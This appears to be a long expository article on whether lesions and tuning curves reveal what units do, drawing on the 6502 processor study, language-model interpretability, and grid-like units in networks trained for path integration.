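Jonas and Kording lesioned every transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Lesions of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and lesions of 1,560 stopped all three. A further 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

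An experimenter who knew nothing about processors could easily mistake one of the last 186 for a transistor dedicated to Donkey Kong. The chip came out in 1975, six years before the game, so its designers cannot have set a transistor aside for it. The transistors carry out simple, general functions, and the three games use different ones while booting. Suppose that forcing a certain transistor on makes an adder fail to carry the 1 whenever it adds two odd numbers. If only Donkey Kong adds two odd numbers before its first frame, the lesion will stop Donkey Kong but not the other two games. The transistor still performs the same function in all three games, and the lesion would also stop a fourth game that needed the same addition.

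Unlike the tuning to luminance, this effect is causal, since the lesion does stop one game and not the others. But showing that a game fails without a transistor does not show what the transistor is for, even if the intervention is perfectly clean. Wang and Kording's perturbations illustrate the difference. The transistors they examined had similar effects on other transistors whichever game was running, but those effects could change greatly from moment to moment. One transistor influenced few others at two of the times they tested and many at a third.

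The 1,565 lesions without effect are also hard to interpret. Forcing a transistor on changes nothing if it is already on throughout booting, even if every game depends on that transistor. Others may matter only after the first frame, for instance when a player moves the joystick. Conversely, some lesions may have stopped a game only because a transistor stuck on disrupts its neighbours.

Jonas and Kording's results show that tuning curves and lesions can each suggest a false role for a transistor when used alone. The results do not show how well tuning predicts the effect of a lesion, even on this chip, because Jonas and Kording do not report whether lesioning the tuned transistors stopped Space Invaders from running.

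Jonas and Kording expect that lesions would be much more informative if the experimenter could control which instructions the processor was executing, for example by making it do the same sum at every step. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes setting the inputs of a small group of transistors and observing its output. Two inputs have four combinations, and if the output is on only when both inputs are on, the group must be computing AND. An experimenter could then work up from gates to adders. Benster acknowledges that it is difficult to know which parts to group together in a system that nobody designed.

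### Whether the chip is a fair comparison

Before the study was published, Jonas presented it at a workshop where, he recalls, some of the audience said they had had the same idea years earlier and others accused him of attacking a straw man. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains behave variably and have redundant circuits that can take over from damaged ones, while a processor does the same thing every time. In a brain, he says, "the software is the hardware", whereas a processor runs software that is separate from its hardware.

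Jonas and Kording agree that generalising from processors to brains calls for caution, but reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts. This answers Sejnowski's points about variability and redundancy quite well, because redundancy makes the effects of single lesions harder to interpret, as with the two copies of one unit.

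It does not fully answer his point about software. The 6502's designers made circuits that any program could use, so no particular transistor is specific to aliens or barrels. Training a network on a task changes each weight according to its effect on performance, so a unit can come to specialise in something the task requires. A unit's tuning to the outside world could therefore be a better guide to its role than a transistor's tuning is. Training does not guarantee this, because it rewards the output of the whole network and may spread a variable over many units.

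Experiments suggest that tuning is an inconsistent guide to function in brains too. Benster describes work by Vladimirov and colleagues, who imaged nearly every neuron in the brains of larval zebrafish as the fish swam against an apparent current, then used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons with similar tuning. Destroying some groups tuned to swimming made the fish swim less vigorously, as expected. But destroying an area that researchers thought important for swimming made the fish swim more often. Benster notes that brain lesions tend to change behaviour subtly, whereas the chip either crashes or runs. That contrast is partly due to the test, because Jonas and Kording recorded only whether the first frame appeared.

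Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, accepts the case for testing methods but prefers trained networks to processors. Like brains, these networks combine weighted inputs in many units at once. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, which she counts as an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may credit a method with finding it. That bias would have favoured the methods in the processor study, so it cannot explain their failure there. Lindsay instead judges an analysis by whether it leads to a new experiment whose result confirms it. The luminance tuning would have been easy to test this way. If a transistor sets the brightness of pixels, forcing it on should change their brightness but not their position or timing. Researchers can apply the same test to networks that have learned to play arcade games, and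 can lesion every unit to do so.

### From processors to language models

Kording himself came to doubt that trained networks would be easier to understand than the chip. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. There are so many weights because they store facts about a complicated world, and no short description can replace those facts. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying how a network learns rather than its tuning or connections. Their argument is against expecting a compact account of the whole network, and it leaves open whether an experimenter can correctly identify what a particular unit does.

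In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) argues that interpretability research on large language models repeats the mistake of the processor study by laying "correlation maps" over systems without a theory of their structure. He adds that GPT-3 must be even harder to understand because it has 175 billion parameters, against the chip's 3,510 transistors. The comparison is loose, since a parameter is closer to a connection than to a transistor. Seol also lists activation patching as a correlational method, but it is an intervention, in which researchers replace part of a network's activity with activity from another input and measure the change in its output. Patching can mislead, as the Donkey Kong lesions did, but not because it is correlational.

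*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's essay updated in 2026, takes a more hopeful view. Engineers design the layers of a computer separately, so that a change in one need not disturb the others. Brains and language models change gradually and as a whole, and the essay argues that this ties their internal activity more closely to the things they deal with. It cites as evidence that researchers have found many interpretable units in language models and have steered the models' output by changing the activity of such units.

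The steering results are the stronger part of this evidence because they involve interventions. The number of interpretable units is harder to compare with the processor study. Jonas and Kording tested 3,510 transistors against one outside variable, whereas people studying language models have searched millions of candidate features and could choose any label for each. A larger search finds more matches even if the systems are equally opaque. The essay concludes that researchers can find variables inside brains and language models and sometimes use them to change behaviour, but cannot yet explain either system as exactly as an engineer explains an engine.

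## Grid-like units in networks trained to navigate

Unlike the transistors of the 6502, the units of a trained network can specialise in the network's task, and experimenters can repeat the training with a different task or settings to find out where the specialisation comes from. They have done this extensively with networks trained to track their own position. Some of these networks develop units that resemble grid cells, which are neurons with unusually regular tuning curves, and researchers have argued for years about what produces these units.

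### Grid cells and path integration

A grid cell fires at many places in a room, and those places form a regular triangular lattice over the floor. Neuroscientists described this pattern in 2005 in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus, where place cells are found. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. A rat has several modules, each with its own spacing.

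Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, explain why this arrangement suits path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. If an animal had only place cells with one field each, the active cell and a step north would determine which cell should fire next, but the animal would need a separate cell for every place. Cells with several scattered fields can cover more places, but the animal would have to learn a separate rule for each combination of active cells. In a grid module, the lattices are shifted copies of one another, so the active cell and a step north determine the next cell, whichever field the animal is in. The combination of active cells across modules identifies the place.

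Experiments on animals support the link. Dorrell and Whittington describe an experiment in which researchers removed a type of receptor from a region of the mouse brain that includes the entorhinal cortex. This disrupted grid cells but left other spatially tuned cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration.

### How to compute a grid score

The grid score measures how closely a unit's activity map resembles a triangular lattice. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, computed it for units in a network built at DeepMind. They mapped each unit's activity by computing its tuning curve over a floor divided into 32 by 32 bins. They then computed the correlation between the map and a copy of itself at every shift. A triangular lattice matches itself when shifted by one spacing in any of six directions,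 so its correlations form a central peak surrounded by six others.

The next step is to cut out a ring that contains the six outer peaks but not the central one, rotate it, and correlate it with the unrotated ring. Six evenly spaced peaks line up again after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees and fall into the gaps after 30, 90 or 150 degrees. If c₆₀ is the correlation after a turn of 60 degrees, and so on, the score is:

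grid score = min(c₆₀, c₁₂₀) − max(c₃₀, c₉₀, c₁₅₀)

For example, if the correlations are 0.8 and 0.7 at 60 and 120 degrees, and −0.4, −0.2 and −0.3 at the other three angles, the score is 0.7 − (−0.2) = 0.9. A perfect square lattice lines up with itself after a 90-degree rotation, so c₉₀ is 1 and the score cannot be above 0. Banino and colleagues repeated the calculation for rings of several sizes and kept the highest score.

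A unit can score highly without having a lattice. If it is active at just three places that form an equilateral triangle, six shifts move one of these places onto another, and these shifts form a regular hexagon. The unit's correlation map therefore has the same six peaks as a lattice's. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) shows high-scoring units with triangular symmetry but no repeating pattern, and treats the number of high scores as an upper limit on the number of grid cells.

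To set a chance level, Banino and colleagues cut each unit's map into its separate fields, scattered them at random 100 times and recomputed the score each time. The 95th percentile of these scores, averaged over units, was 0.37. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used a threshold of 0.8 in their main comparison, and *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) uses 0.3. In that model, 58 recurrently driven units passed at 0.3, but 542 units showed grid-like activity when the threshold was 0.1, including some whose distorted fields formed no regular lattice. Counts of grid-like units from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

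### Lattices in a network of 100 units

In *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks of 100 recurrent units on path integration. At each of 500 time steps, a network received the speed and direction of a simulated animal and had to output the animal's x and y coordinates. Training also penalised large input and output weights and high activity, and every unit received random noise.

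After training, some units were active at places on a regular lattice. Others were active along a wall, in parallel bands or in irregular patches. Neuroscientists have reported all of these patterns in the entorhinal cortex. Cueva and Wei concluded that cells with these patterns "may be a natural solution for representing space efficiently" in a circuit with mostly recurrent connections.

The shape of the lattice depended on the shape of the arena. Networks trained in a square arena tended to develop rectangular lattices, and those trained in triangular or hexagonal arenas developed lattices closer to triangular. In rats, the lattice is often triangular even in a square room. Cueva and Wei note that laboratory rats have presumably explored spaces of other shapes too, and suggest testing whether rats raised in a single square enclosure develop square lattices. The units' lattices also repeated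 only a few times across the floor, which makes them harder to distinguish from a few patches that happen to be evenly spaced.

### DeepMind's navigating agent

Banino and colleagues first trained a path-integration network separately from any agent. It had 128 LSTM units, which are recurrent units that can hold information over many time steps. These fed a linear layer of 512 units, each computing a weighted sum of its inputs. The linear layer fed output units trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. During training, a procedure called dropout switched off a random half of the linear layer at every step.

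After 15 seconds of simulated movement in a square 2.2 metres wide, the trained network's estimate of its position was off by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 centimetres before training. Of the 512 units in the linear layer, 129 (25.2%) passed the grid-score threshold, whereas about 26 units would pass by chance. Banino and colleagues retrained the network 100 times, and an average of 23% of the units passed. When they trained it without dropout, no grid-like units appeared.

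They then built an agent from three networks:

- A vision network estimated the agent's position from the image in front of it, but passed this estimate on only 5% of the time.
- A grid network of the kind just described, with 256 units in its linear layer, tracked the position from the agent's velocity and the occasional visual estimate. In the arena, 21.4% of its units were grid-like.
- A policy network of 256 recurrent units chose the actions. Its inputs included the current activity of the linear layer and a stored copy of that layer's activity from the last time the agent had reached the goal, which Banino and colleagues call the goal grid code.

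The policy network could in principle compare the current activity with the stored copy to compute the direction and distance to the goal, then steer the agent straight there. Banino and colleagues call this vector-based navigation.

The agent had to find a hidden goal in a square arena 2.5 metres wide. Each arrival earned 10 points and moved the agent to a random new location, and an episode lasted 90 seconds. The agent averaged 289 points. An otherwise similar agent, which received simulated place-cell activity instead, averaged 238. In a harder environment with several rooms, the agent averaged 346.5 points, while a professional human player averaged 261 after only ten episodes of practice. The scores do not show which units the agent depended on, because the comparisons test the whole design and nearly four fifths of the units in the linear layer were not grid-like.

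In a more informative experiment, Banino and colleagues replaced the stored goal code with the linear layer's activity from a random point in the arena. The agent went directly to that point and circled it, although there was no goal there. The agent clearly used the stored activity as the location of the goal, because it went where this hypothesis predicted. But the experiment replaced the activity of all 256 units at once, so it could not separate the effect of the grid-like units from that of the rest.

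### Removing grid-like units from the goal code

To test the grid-like units specifically, Banino and colleagues set a quarter of the units in the goal code to zero. An agent trained only with the complete goal code would probably have failed regardless of which units were missing, so they trained agents with a random 20% of the units set to zero, choosing a new set every 100 training steps. They then ran the best-performing agent for 100 episodes in each condition.

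| Units set to zero in the goal code | Average score |
|---|---|
| The 64 with the highest grid scores | 126.1 |
| 64 at random, sparing those strongly tuned to head direction | 152.5 |
| 64 with several fields but a grid score below 0.37 | 151.7 |

Removing the most grid-like units lowered the agent's score by about 26 points more than removing other units at random, or between two and three fewer arrivals at the goal per episode. It also made the distance to the goal harder to decode from the policy network, with a correlation between decoded and true distance of 0.38, compared with 0.45 after random removal. Banino and colleagues conclude that the grid-like units have a role in vector-based navigation. They attribute the modest size of the effect to training the agent with some units missing.

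This was the main early evidence that grid-like units help an artificial agent behave well, and it is much stronger evidence than a recording alone. All three conditions removed the same number of units, and the units removed in the third condition had about as many fields as the grid-like ones. Grid scores therefore predicted, to some extent, which units mattered to the agent's performance.

However, the size of the effect is uncertain. The difference is 0.38 standard deviations, so scores varied far more between episodes than between conditions. Banino and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.42, but 100 independent episodes per condition would normally give about 0.10 to 0.66. They also tested only one trained agent, so the result does not show how much the effect varies between agents. The 289-point score is from the standard agent, which trained with a complete goal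 code, so it is not a suitable baseline for the scores in the table.

The experiment also tested a narrower role than neuroscientists usually give grid cells. The procedure was a lesion because the policy network could react to the loss, although Banino and colleagues also call it silencing. But they removed units only from the stored memory of the goal. The grid network continued to track the agent's position with all its units, so the experiment did not test whether grid-like units perform path integration.

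Removing these units also does not show that their lattice pattern made them useful. Units with high grid scores may have carried more information about position or had larger weights into the policy network, and the controls did not match the groups on either. If this agent had as many grid-like units as the standard one, about 55 of 256, then the 64 units that Banino and colleagues removed included a few below the threshold for counting as grid-like.

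### Could the lattices be noise?

Sorscher and colleagues, who trained their own path-integration networks, doubted that Banino's units had real lattices. They argued, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, that the hexagonal patterns were indistinguishable from low-pass filtered noise. Giving every bin of a map a random number and then blurring the map produces such noise. Blurring removes the fine detail and leaves smooth blobs of similar size. Two blobs cannot lie much closer together than the width of the blur, so the blobs are often spaced fairly evenly, and in some maps they happen to form a rough hexagon.

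Banino's chance test may not rule out blurred noise as the source of the grid-like maps. The test scattered each unit's fields at random, which could easily space them less evenly than blurred noise does, so a noise-like map might still pass. The pass rate was a consistent 23% across 100 retrained networks, but blurred noise would also pass at a steady rate. The spacings are harder to explain as noise. They clustered around 47, 70 and 106 centimetres, and noise with a single amount of blur would not obviously form three clusters. Dorrell and Whittington still mention the concern in their review and describe the units as only "somewhat griddy".

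Even if the objection is right, lesioning the highest-scoring units still made the agent do worse. The explanation would change, though, because those units would have something other than a lattice in common.

### Why path integration leaves the tuning open

The linear layer in Banino's network affects the outputs only through weighted sums of its 512 activities. Replacing these activities with 512 different mixtures of them, and adjusting the later weights to undo the mixing, would change every unit's tuning curve but leave the network's outputs the same. The accuracy of path integration therefore cannot determine the units' tuning curves. Dropout can influence them because it switches off individual units, so it matters how the network divides information among them. This fits the finding that grid-like units appeared only with dropout.

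A network's target outputs can shape its tuning even more directly. Sorscher and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to output the activity of unusual place cells. Each cell had a bump of activity around one location and a ring of inhibition around the bump, the shape of a narrow bell curve minus a wide one. When the activity of the network's units could not be negative, their tuning formed clear triangular lattices that all had the same orientation. Sorscher and colleagues proposed a theory to explain this, and concluded that preventing negative activity robustly produces hexagonal patterns.

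A simplified calculation shows how the theory works. Suppose the narrow bump has width σ₁, the wide one has width σ₂, and both have the same total. A pattern in space can be broken down into waves, and the strength of the wave with frequency k in this output is:

F(k) = exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

At k = 0 (uniform activity), both terms are 1 and cancel. For very fine waves, both are close to 0. The strongest wave lies in between, at k² = 2 ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²). For widths of 12 and 24 centimetres, its wavelength is 78 centimetres. A network with few units can best reproduce the outputs by representing waves near this frequency, because the outputs vary most there. Three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a triangular lattice, which the non-negativity constraint on activity favours over a square lattice.

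If the outputs are bumps without inhibition, only the first term remains. It is largest at k = 0, so no repeating pattern stands out. In this account, the lattice and its spacing come largely from the shape of the outputs, which the researcher chooses.

### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how much the choice of outputs matters by training more than 11,000 networks on path integration. They varied the type of recurrent unit, activation function, training algorithm, amount of dropout and random starting weights. They also varied the target, the form in which the network had to report its position, using x and y coordinates, polar coordinates, plain bumps or bumps with an inhibitory surround. They counted a network as having learned the task if its estimate was within 10 centimetres of the true position, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored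 above the threshold.

Most networks learned to path integrate, but few had any grid-like units. Lattices did not appear when the targets were coordinates or plain bumps, and they appeared with an inhibitory surround only for a narrow range of shapes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that earlier papers described the target as the difference between two bumps of equal height, whereas the published code scaled the bumps to have equal totals. Equal totals make the uniform component cancel in the formula above. With equal heights, the wide bump has the larger total, so the uniform component remains, and networks trained on that target developed no lattices.

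Networks trained on targets more like real place cells, which often have several fields of different sizes, estimated position just as accurately but had no grid-like units. In the networks that did develop lattices, the spacing increased with the width of the target bumps. Nearly every network had only one module, so training on the task was not enough to produce the several modules found in the brain.

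The share of networks with grid-like units depends on which settings the researchers chose to sweep, and Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before. The share is therefore not the probability that path integration produces such units. The comparisons between targets are much stronger evidence, because the lattices appeared with some targets and not with others while the task and the accuracy stayed the same.

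In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), a network similar to Banino's developed hexagonal lattices only with a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of each weight update. Square lattices began to appear at a higher learning rate.

### The reply and the 2026 review

Sorscher and colleagues published a rebuttal, and Schaeffer and colleagues responded with two more papers. Dorrell and Whittington, whose drafts Sorscher, Schaeffer and Khona all read, review the exchange. They find the need for finely tuned settings interesting but don't think it rules out Sorscher's account, since the brain could use those settings. Sorscher's theory also predicts that most targets won't produce lattices, so a large number of failures doesn't refute it.

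Schaeffer and colleagues ran a harder test by identifying the range of target shapes for which the theory predicts lattices and comparing networks inside and outside it. They found no lattices outside the range, but most networks inside it had none either. In a dense search within the range, only one of 1,086 networks had better grid scores than networks with the target already known to work, and two more copies of that network with different starting weights scored poorly. The theory therefore seems to give a necessary but not sufficient condition for lattices in these networks.

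Dorrell and Whittington see a more serious problem in the targets. The lattices depend on the targets' inhibitory surround, but plain bumps fit hippocampal place cells better. They also argue that the literature is converging on three conditions that together explain grid cells: the activity must encode position precisely, permit path integration, and respect biological limits such as low, nonnegative firing rates.

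One argument for path integration is based on how the lattices in a group relate to one another. Several models produce triangular lattices without path integration, but in two orientations 30 degrees apart, which does not happen within a real module. When researchers add path integration to these models, the lattices line up. Dorrell and Whittington explain that aligned lattices make places harder to tell apart, because if one cell in a module cannot distinguish two places, neither can any other cell in it. A code designed only to identify places would therefore do better with lattices that differ, whereas path integration benefits from lattices that are shifted copies of one another.

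To get several modules, a model also needs a training objective that stops rewarding the network for separating its activity at two places once the two patterns are clearly different. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that produce several modules without building them in. One is their own, which gives them a stake in this conclusion. The other is from Schaeffer and colleagues, who criticized the earlier networks but have themselves obtained grid-like units by training on path integration together with several other objectives.

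No model yet reproduces all the main properties of grid cells, including the presence of neighbouring cells that combine a lattice with a preferred heading. The models also differ from the brain in mechanism. In standard recurrent networks, units with band-like maps seem to do the path integration, and the network can still integrate paths without its grid-like units.

### Inferring a task from a tuned unit

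Grid-like units in a trained network may depend on the task, the other training settings, or both, so researchers have to vary the task and settings separately before attributing the units to the task. Schaeffer and colleagues kept the task, path integration, but changed the training target, and the lattices disappeared. Path integration is therefore not sufficient to produce them. It does not appear to be necessary for lattice-like tuning either. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* reports such units in a network that navigated by vision and, without memory, could not add up its movements.

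Schaeffer and colleagues point out that different objectives can lead to the same tuning, and that one objective can have many solutions with different tuning. A network with realistic grid cells could therefore have learned an objective that the brain does not have, and a network with the brain's objective could lack grid cells.

A network can match neural recordings closely without having many grid-like units. Networks trained with Sorscher's type of target had few such units and only one module, yet they predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that these networks did well simply because the statistical model had a richer set of maps to combine. They found that networks whose maps varied in more independent ways predicted the mouse data better, though they call this evidence preliminary.

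Relations between units can narrow down what a network learned to do further than one unit's tuning curve can. Many objectives can give a single unit a triangular lattice, but a group of units whose lattices share the same spacing and orientation has so far been difficult to obtain without path integration. It is therefore more informative to compare the orientations and shifts of grid-like units as well as count them.

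## Removing grid-like and toroidal units from a path-integration network

If relations between units are better evidence of a network's task than a single unit's lattice, they might also better indicate which units the network needs. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*. They removed either the units with the highest grid scores or a set of units that jointly behaved like a grid module from a trained network, and measured how well it could still track its position. Banino and colleagues had removed grid-like units only from an agent's stored memory of its goal, which did not affect path integration itself.

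In the study's 2022 preprint, Schøyen and colleagues explain that current animal experiments cannot test whether grid cells are crucial for path integration, so they used a computational model.

### One network in three environments

The network follows Sorscher's design. It has 4,096 recurrent units whose activity cannot be negative. They receive the velocity of a simulated animal at every step and feed 512 output units, which are trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells with an inhibitory surround. The network starts each path with the place-cell activity for the starting position, then has to update its position estimate for 20 steps from velocity alone. Schøyen and colleagues calculate this estimate by averaging the preferred locations of the three most active output units.

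The network was trained in three square environments, each 2.2 metres wide. They differed only in the place cells, which had new, random preferred locations in each. Place cells in the hippocampus change similarly when an animal enters a different room, which neuroscientists call remapping. After training, the network tracked its position well in all three environments. In a fourth, with an arrangement of place cells it had not been trained on, it did about as badly as before training.

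Some units developed triangular lattices in every environment. Others had a lattice in one environment and irregular patches in another, and 954 units were silent everywhere.

### How the clustering worked

Schøyen and colleagues sorted the units by the symmetry of their activity maps. They trimmed each map to a disc, rotated it by 360 angles and computed the Pearson correlation between the original and each rotated copy, which gave each unit a profile of 360 correlations. These profiles can distinguish, for example, a triangular lattice, which can match itself every 60 degrees, from parallel stripes, which match themselves only after a half-turn. They then used one algorithm, UMAP, to place units with similar profiles close together on a plane, and another, DBSCAN, to identify the dense groups. After excluding the silent units and 11 very active, weakly tuned ones, they obtained 18 clusters.

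The clustering therefore compared each unit's map with itself and did not use correlations between the activities of different units, so two units could be assigned to the same cluster without ever being active together.

Three of the clusters contained band-like units, which are active in parallel stripes across the floor. The stripes in the three clusters ran at about 60 degrees to one another. Schøyen and colleagues merged these clusters by hand into one set of 604 units before examining their joint activity. The activity of all 604 units at one position on the floor defines a point in a 604-dimensional space, and the points for all positions form a shape. To identify the shape, the researchers reduced the data to six dimensions and then used persistent homology, a method that grows a ball around every point and records how long loops and cavities last as the balls merge. A torus, the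 surface of a doughnut, has two independent loops and encloses one cavity. The points formed a torus in all three environments, so Schøyen and colleagues call the band-like units toroidal cells.

It is easy to see why stripes can produce a torus. The activity of a band-like unit depends only on how far the animal has moved across the stripes, and it starts again after each stripe spacing s. Position across the stripes therefore corresponds to an angle on a ring:

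φ = 2π (k · x) / s

Here x is the animal's position and k is a vector of length 1 pointing across the stripes. A second set of stripes in another direction gives a second ring, and the two rings together make a torus. The third set adds no dimension. If the three vectors point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the middle one is the sum of the other two, so φ₂ = φ₁ + φ₃.

As in Sorscher's theory, the three stripe patterns add up to a triangular lattice. A set of band-like units can therefore carry the same information about position as a grid module, even though none of the units has a lattice pattern. The joint activity of a grid module in animals also forms a torus.

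Band-like units have low grid scores because their stripes do not line up with the original pattern when rotated by 60 degrees. Only 56 of the 604 toroidal units were among the 604 units with the highest grid scores. Two independent random sets of this size would share about 89 of the 4,096 units, and Schøyen and colleagues put the probability of an overlap as small as 56 at around 1 in 10,000. Counting only active units widens the gap, since two random sets drawn from the 3,131 clustered units would share about 117.

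### What each removal did

Schøyen and colleagues lesioned units by setting all their incoming weights to zero, which kept those units' activity at zero but let the activity of the rest of the network change in response. They removed up to 360 units, ten at a time and in random order, from the toroidal set, from the 604 units with the highest grid scores, or from the whole network. They repeated each series 30 times, measuring the error at the twentieth step because errors in path integration accumulate along a path.

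Removing units with high grid scores raised the path-integration error about as much as removing random units, while removing toroidal units raised it much faster. With 50 toroidal units removed, the torus remained, though one of its holes was less distinct. With 200 removed, less than 5% of the network, the torus had broken up and the network could barely path integrate.

Schøyen and colleagues drew the random control from all 4,096 units, including the 954 silent ones, so randomly removing 200 units removed only about 153 active ones. This made the control milder than it should have been, but it still did about as much damage as removing 200 units with high grid scores. The grid-like units may therefore have mattered slightly less, on average, than other active units.

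Schøyen and colleagues conclude that the torus performs path integration, because the error rose as the torus broke up. But both changes could be separate effects of the same lesion. They point out that removing 200 random units left the torus intact, but such a removal includes only about 29 toroidal units, which is probably too few to damage the torus.

The break-up of the torus is more informative, because it suggests that the remaining units changed their activity when they lost input from the missing ones. Units would do this in a circuit where they coordinate one another's activity. Deleting 200 of the 604 units from an existing recording, by contrast, would probably leave the torus recognisable, because the other 404 would still cover both rings. Silencing the same 200 units would prevent the change in the remaining units' activity, and so would show how much of the damage came from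 that change and how much from the loss of input to the readout.

The grid-like units may do something other than add up movements. When Schøyen and colleagues removed 100 of them, the error stayed almost constant along the path, whereas a fault in adding up movements should make it grow with every step. Schøyen and colleagues suggest that the grid-like units instead help the readout produce the pattern of place-cell activity, which it has to do equally well at every step.

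Choosing units by grid score, the accepted measure for identifying grid cells, would have produced a set that mattered no more to path integration than a random one. Looking for a torus in the joint activity led to a set that mattered a great deal, but this also depended on the tuning of single units, which was used both to cluster the units and to describe clusters as band-like. The torus gave the researchers a reason to single out three band-like clusters, out of 18, that the grid score would have missed.

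### Stable relations between cells

In animals, neuroscientists have other evidence that the cells in a grid module belong to one circuit. When an animal moves to a different room, the lattices in a module shift, and sometimes rotate, together. If each cell's tuning depended separately on what the animal sees and smells, each lattice should move by a different amount. The joint movement suggests that connections between the cells fix their relations to one another, while the surroundings determine only where the whole pattern sits.

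Pairwise correlations between grid cells can persist even when the lattice disappears from their maps. Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025), in *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation despite switching reference frames*, recorded grid cells in mice that had to find a lever in darkness and then return home. Maps from two sessions of ordinary foraging had a median correlation of 0.81, but maps from foraging and from the task in darkness had a median correlation of only 0.01. The pairwise correlations hardly changed, although the tuning curves alone would suggest that the cells had stopped working as grid cells. Across 1,863 pairs, the correlation between two cells during foraging predicted their correlation in darkness at r = 0.89. The lattices disappeared partly because the cells switched from tracking position in the arena to tracking position relative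 to the lever, so averaging over the arena blurred the maps. The cells' representation of direction also drifted, and this drift predicted which way the mouse headed home.

In *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024) found grid modules without using position. They grouped cells by how their activities correlated at various time lags, and in one mouse this produced a group of 211 cells. The group's joint activity formed a torus both when the mouse explored an open arena and when it ran on a wheel with its head fixed. Each cell was active at the same place on the torus in both conditions. This grouping used pairwise correlations directly, unlike the clustering of the artificial units.

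Such stability is good evidence that the cells are linked, but a lasting common input could also produce it. It also does not show what the cells do. *Topological decoding of grid cell activity* (2025) describes a method that reconstructs an animal's path from the torus of a single module, correct up to a shift, rotation or stretch. One module therefore contains the information needed for path integration, whether or not the brain uses it.

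### Testing for coherent shifts

Schøyen and colleagues looked for the same joint movement in their network. For each toroidal unit, they found the shift that best aligned its maps from two environments, and they found the best rotation in a similar way. For comparison, they simulated ideal grid modules whose lattices moved either together or independently. The distribution of shifts had a single sharp peak when the lattices moved together and was almost even when they moved independently.

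The maps of most toroidal units shifted together along one axis of the square between the first environment and each of the other two. Between the second and third environments, most shifts were close to zero, though less uniform. The average rotation was below 2 degrees in every comparison. One explanation, based on the network's design, is that a new arrangement of place cells starts the network at a different point on the same torus, which shifts every unit's map together. The velocity input stays the same, so the maps don't rotate. The maps of real grid cells can also shift without rotating when a room's context changes but its geometry does not.

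When all of a network's connections can be inspected, researchers don't need to infer a shared circuit from such shifts. The test is still useful for checking whether a sign that neuroscientists rely on also identifies the units that matter. Here it separated the two sets poorly, because the units with high grid scores also shifted fairly coherently and kept their orientation. But their joint activity formed no simple shape and changed between environments. The shift measure also suits lattices better than stripes, because a stripe pattern looks the same when shifted along the stripes.

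The torus was not a general solution that the network could reuse in every environment. Networks trained in 10 or 50 environments learned more slowly, and their errors stayed larger. The units in the network trained in 10 environments had only faint spatial patterns and formed no recognisable torus. A network that learned three environments one after another forgot the earlier ones.

### How far the result reaches

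Schøyen and colleagues chose to keep Sorscher's settings, which are in the narrow range that produces lattices. They expect the torus to be just as sensitive to those settings. Their lesions therefore show which units mattered in one kind of solution to the task, and a network trained with other targets might rely on different ones.

The paths were also short, since 20 steps at the speeds used in training cover about 40 centimetres on average, roughly half the 84-centimetre spacing of the network's lattices. The network received its exact starting position, so even without path integration its estimate would usually have been off by less than the lattice spacing. Longer paths would test each set of units' role much more severely, and might reveal a contribution from the grid-like units that does not show up in 20 steps.

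Unlike the brain's grid patterns, the network's also had a single range of spacings, with no separate modules. Grid cells in several modules can together distinguish many more places than cells in one module, so lattices may have been less useful to this network than they are to an animal.

Besides the toroidal units, two smaller clusters also had a strong effect on the error. They contained units active along the walls, like the border cells found in the entorhinal cortex. In these clusters, the network did need units that fit an established single-unit label. Schøyen and colleagues did not pursue these clusters because they had so few members, but suggest that the units might correct errors at the walls or keep the torus stable.

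### Typical and untypical units

Most neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex are heterogeneous, meaning that they are neither grid cells nor any other textbook type. In *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (2021) asked whether these cells matter less than the textbook types. They used two path-integration networks with gated recurrent units, which can control how much of their previous activity they keep. From each network they removed either every unit with a grid score above 0.3 (21% to 24% of a layer) or every unit with a border score above 0.5 (16% to 20%). For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heterogeneous units, repeating the random selection 100 times.

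Removing units reduced performance by at most 1 to 4%. When Nayebi and colleagues raised the thresholds to include only the most typical grid-like or border-like units, removing those units did about as much harm as removing heterogeneous ones. At the lower thresholds, removing grid-like units did slightly more harm than removing heterogeneous units in one of the two networks and slightly less in the other.

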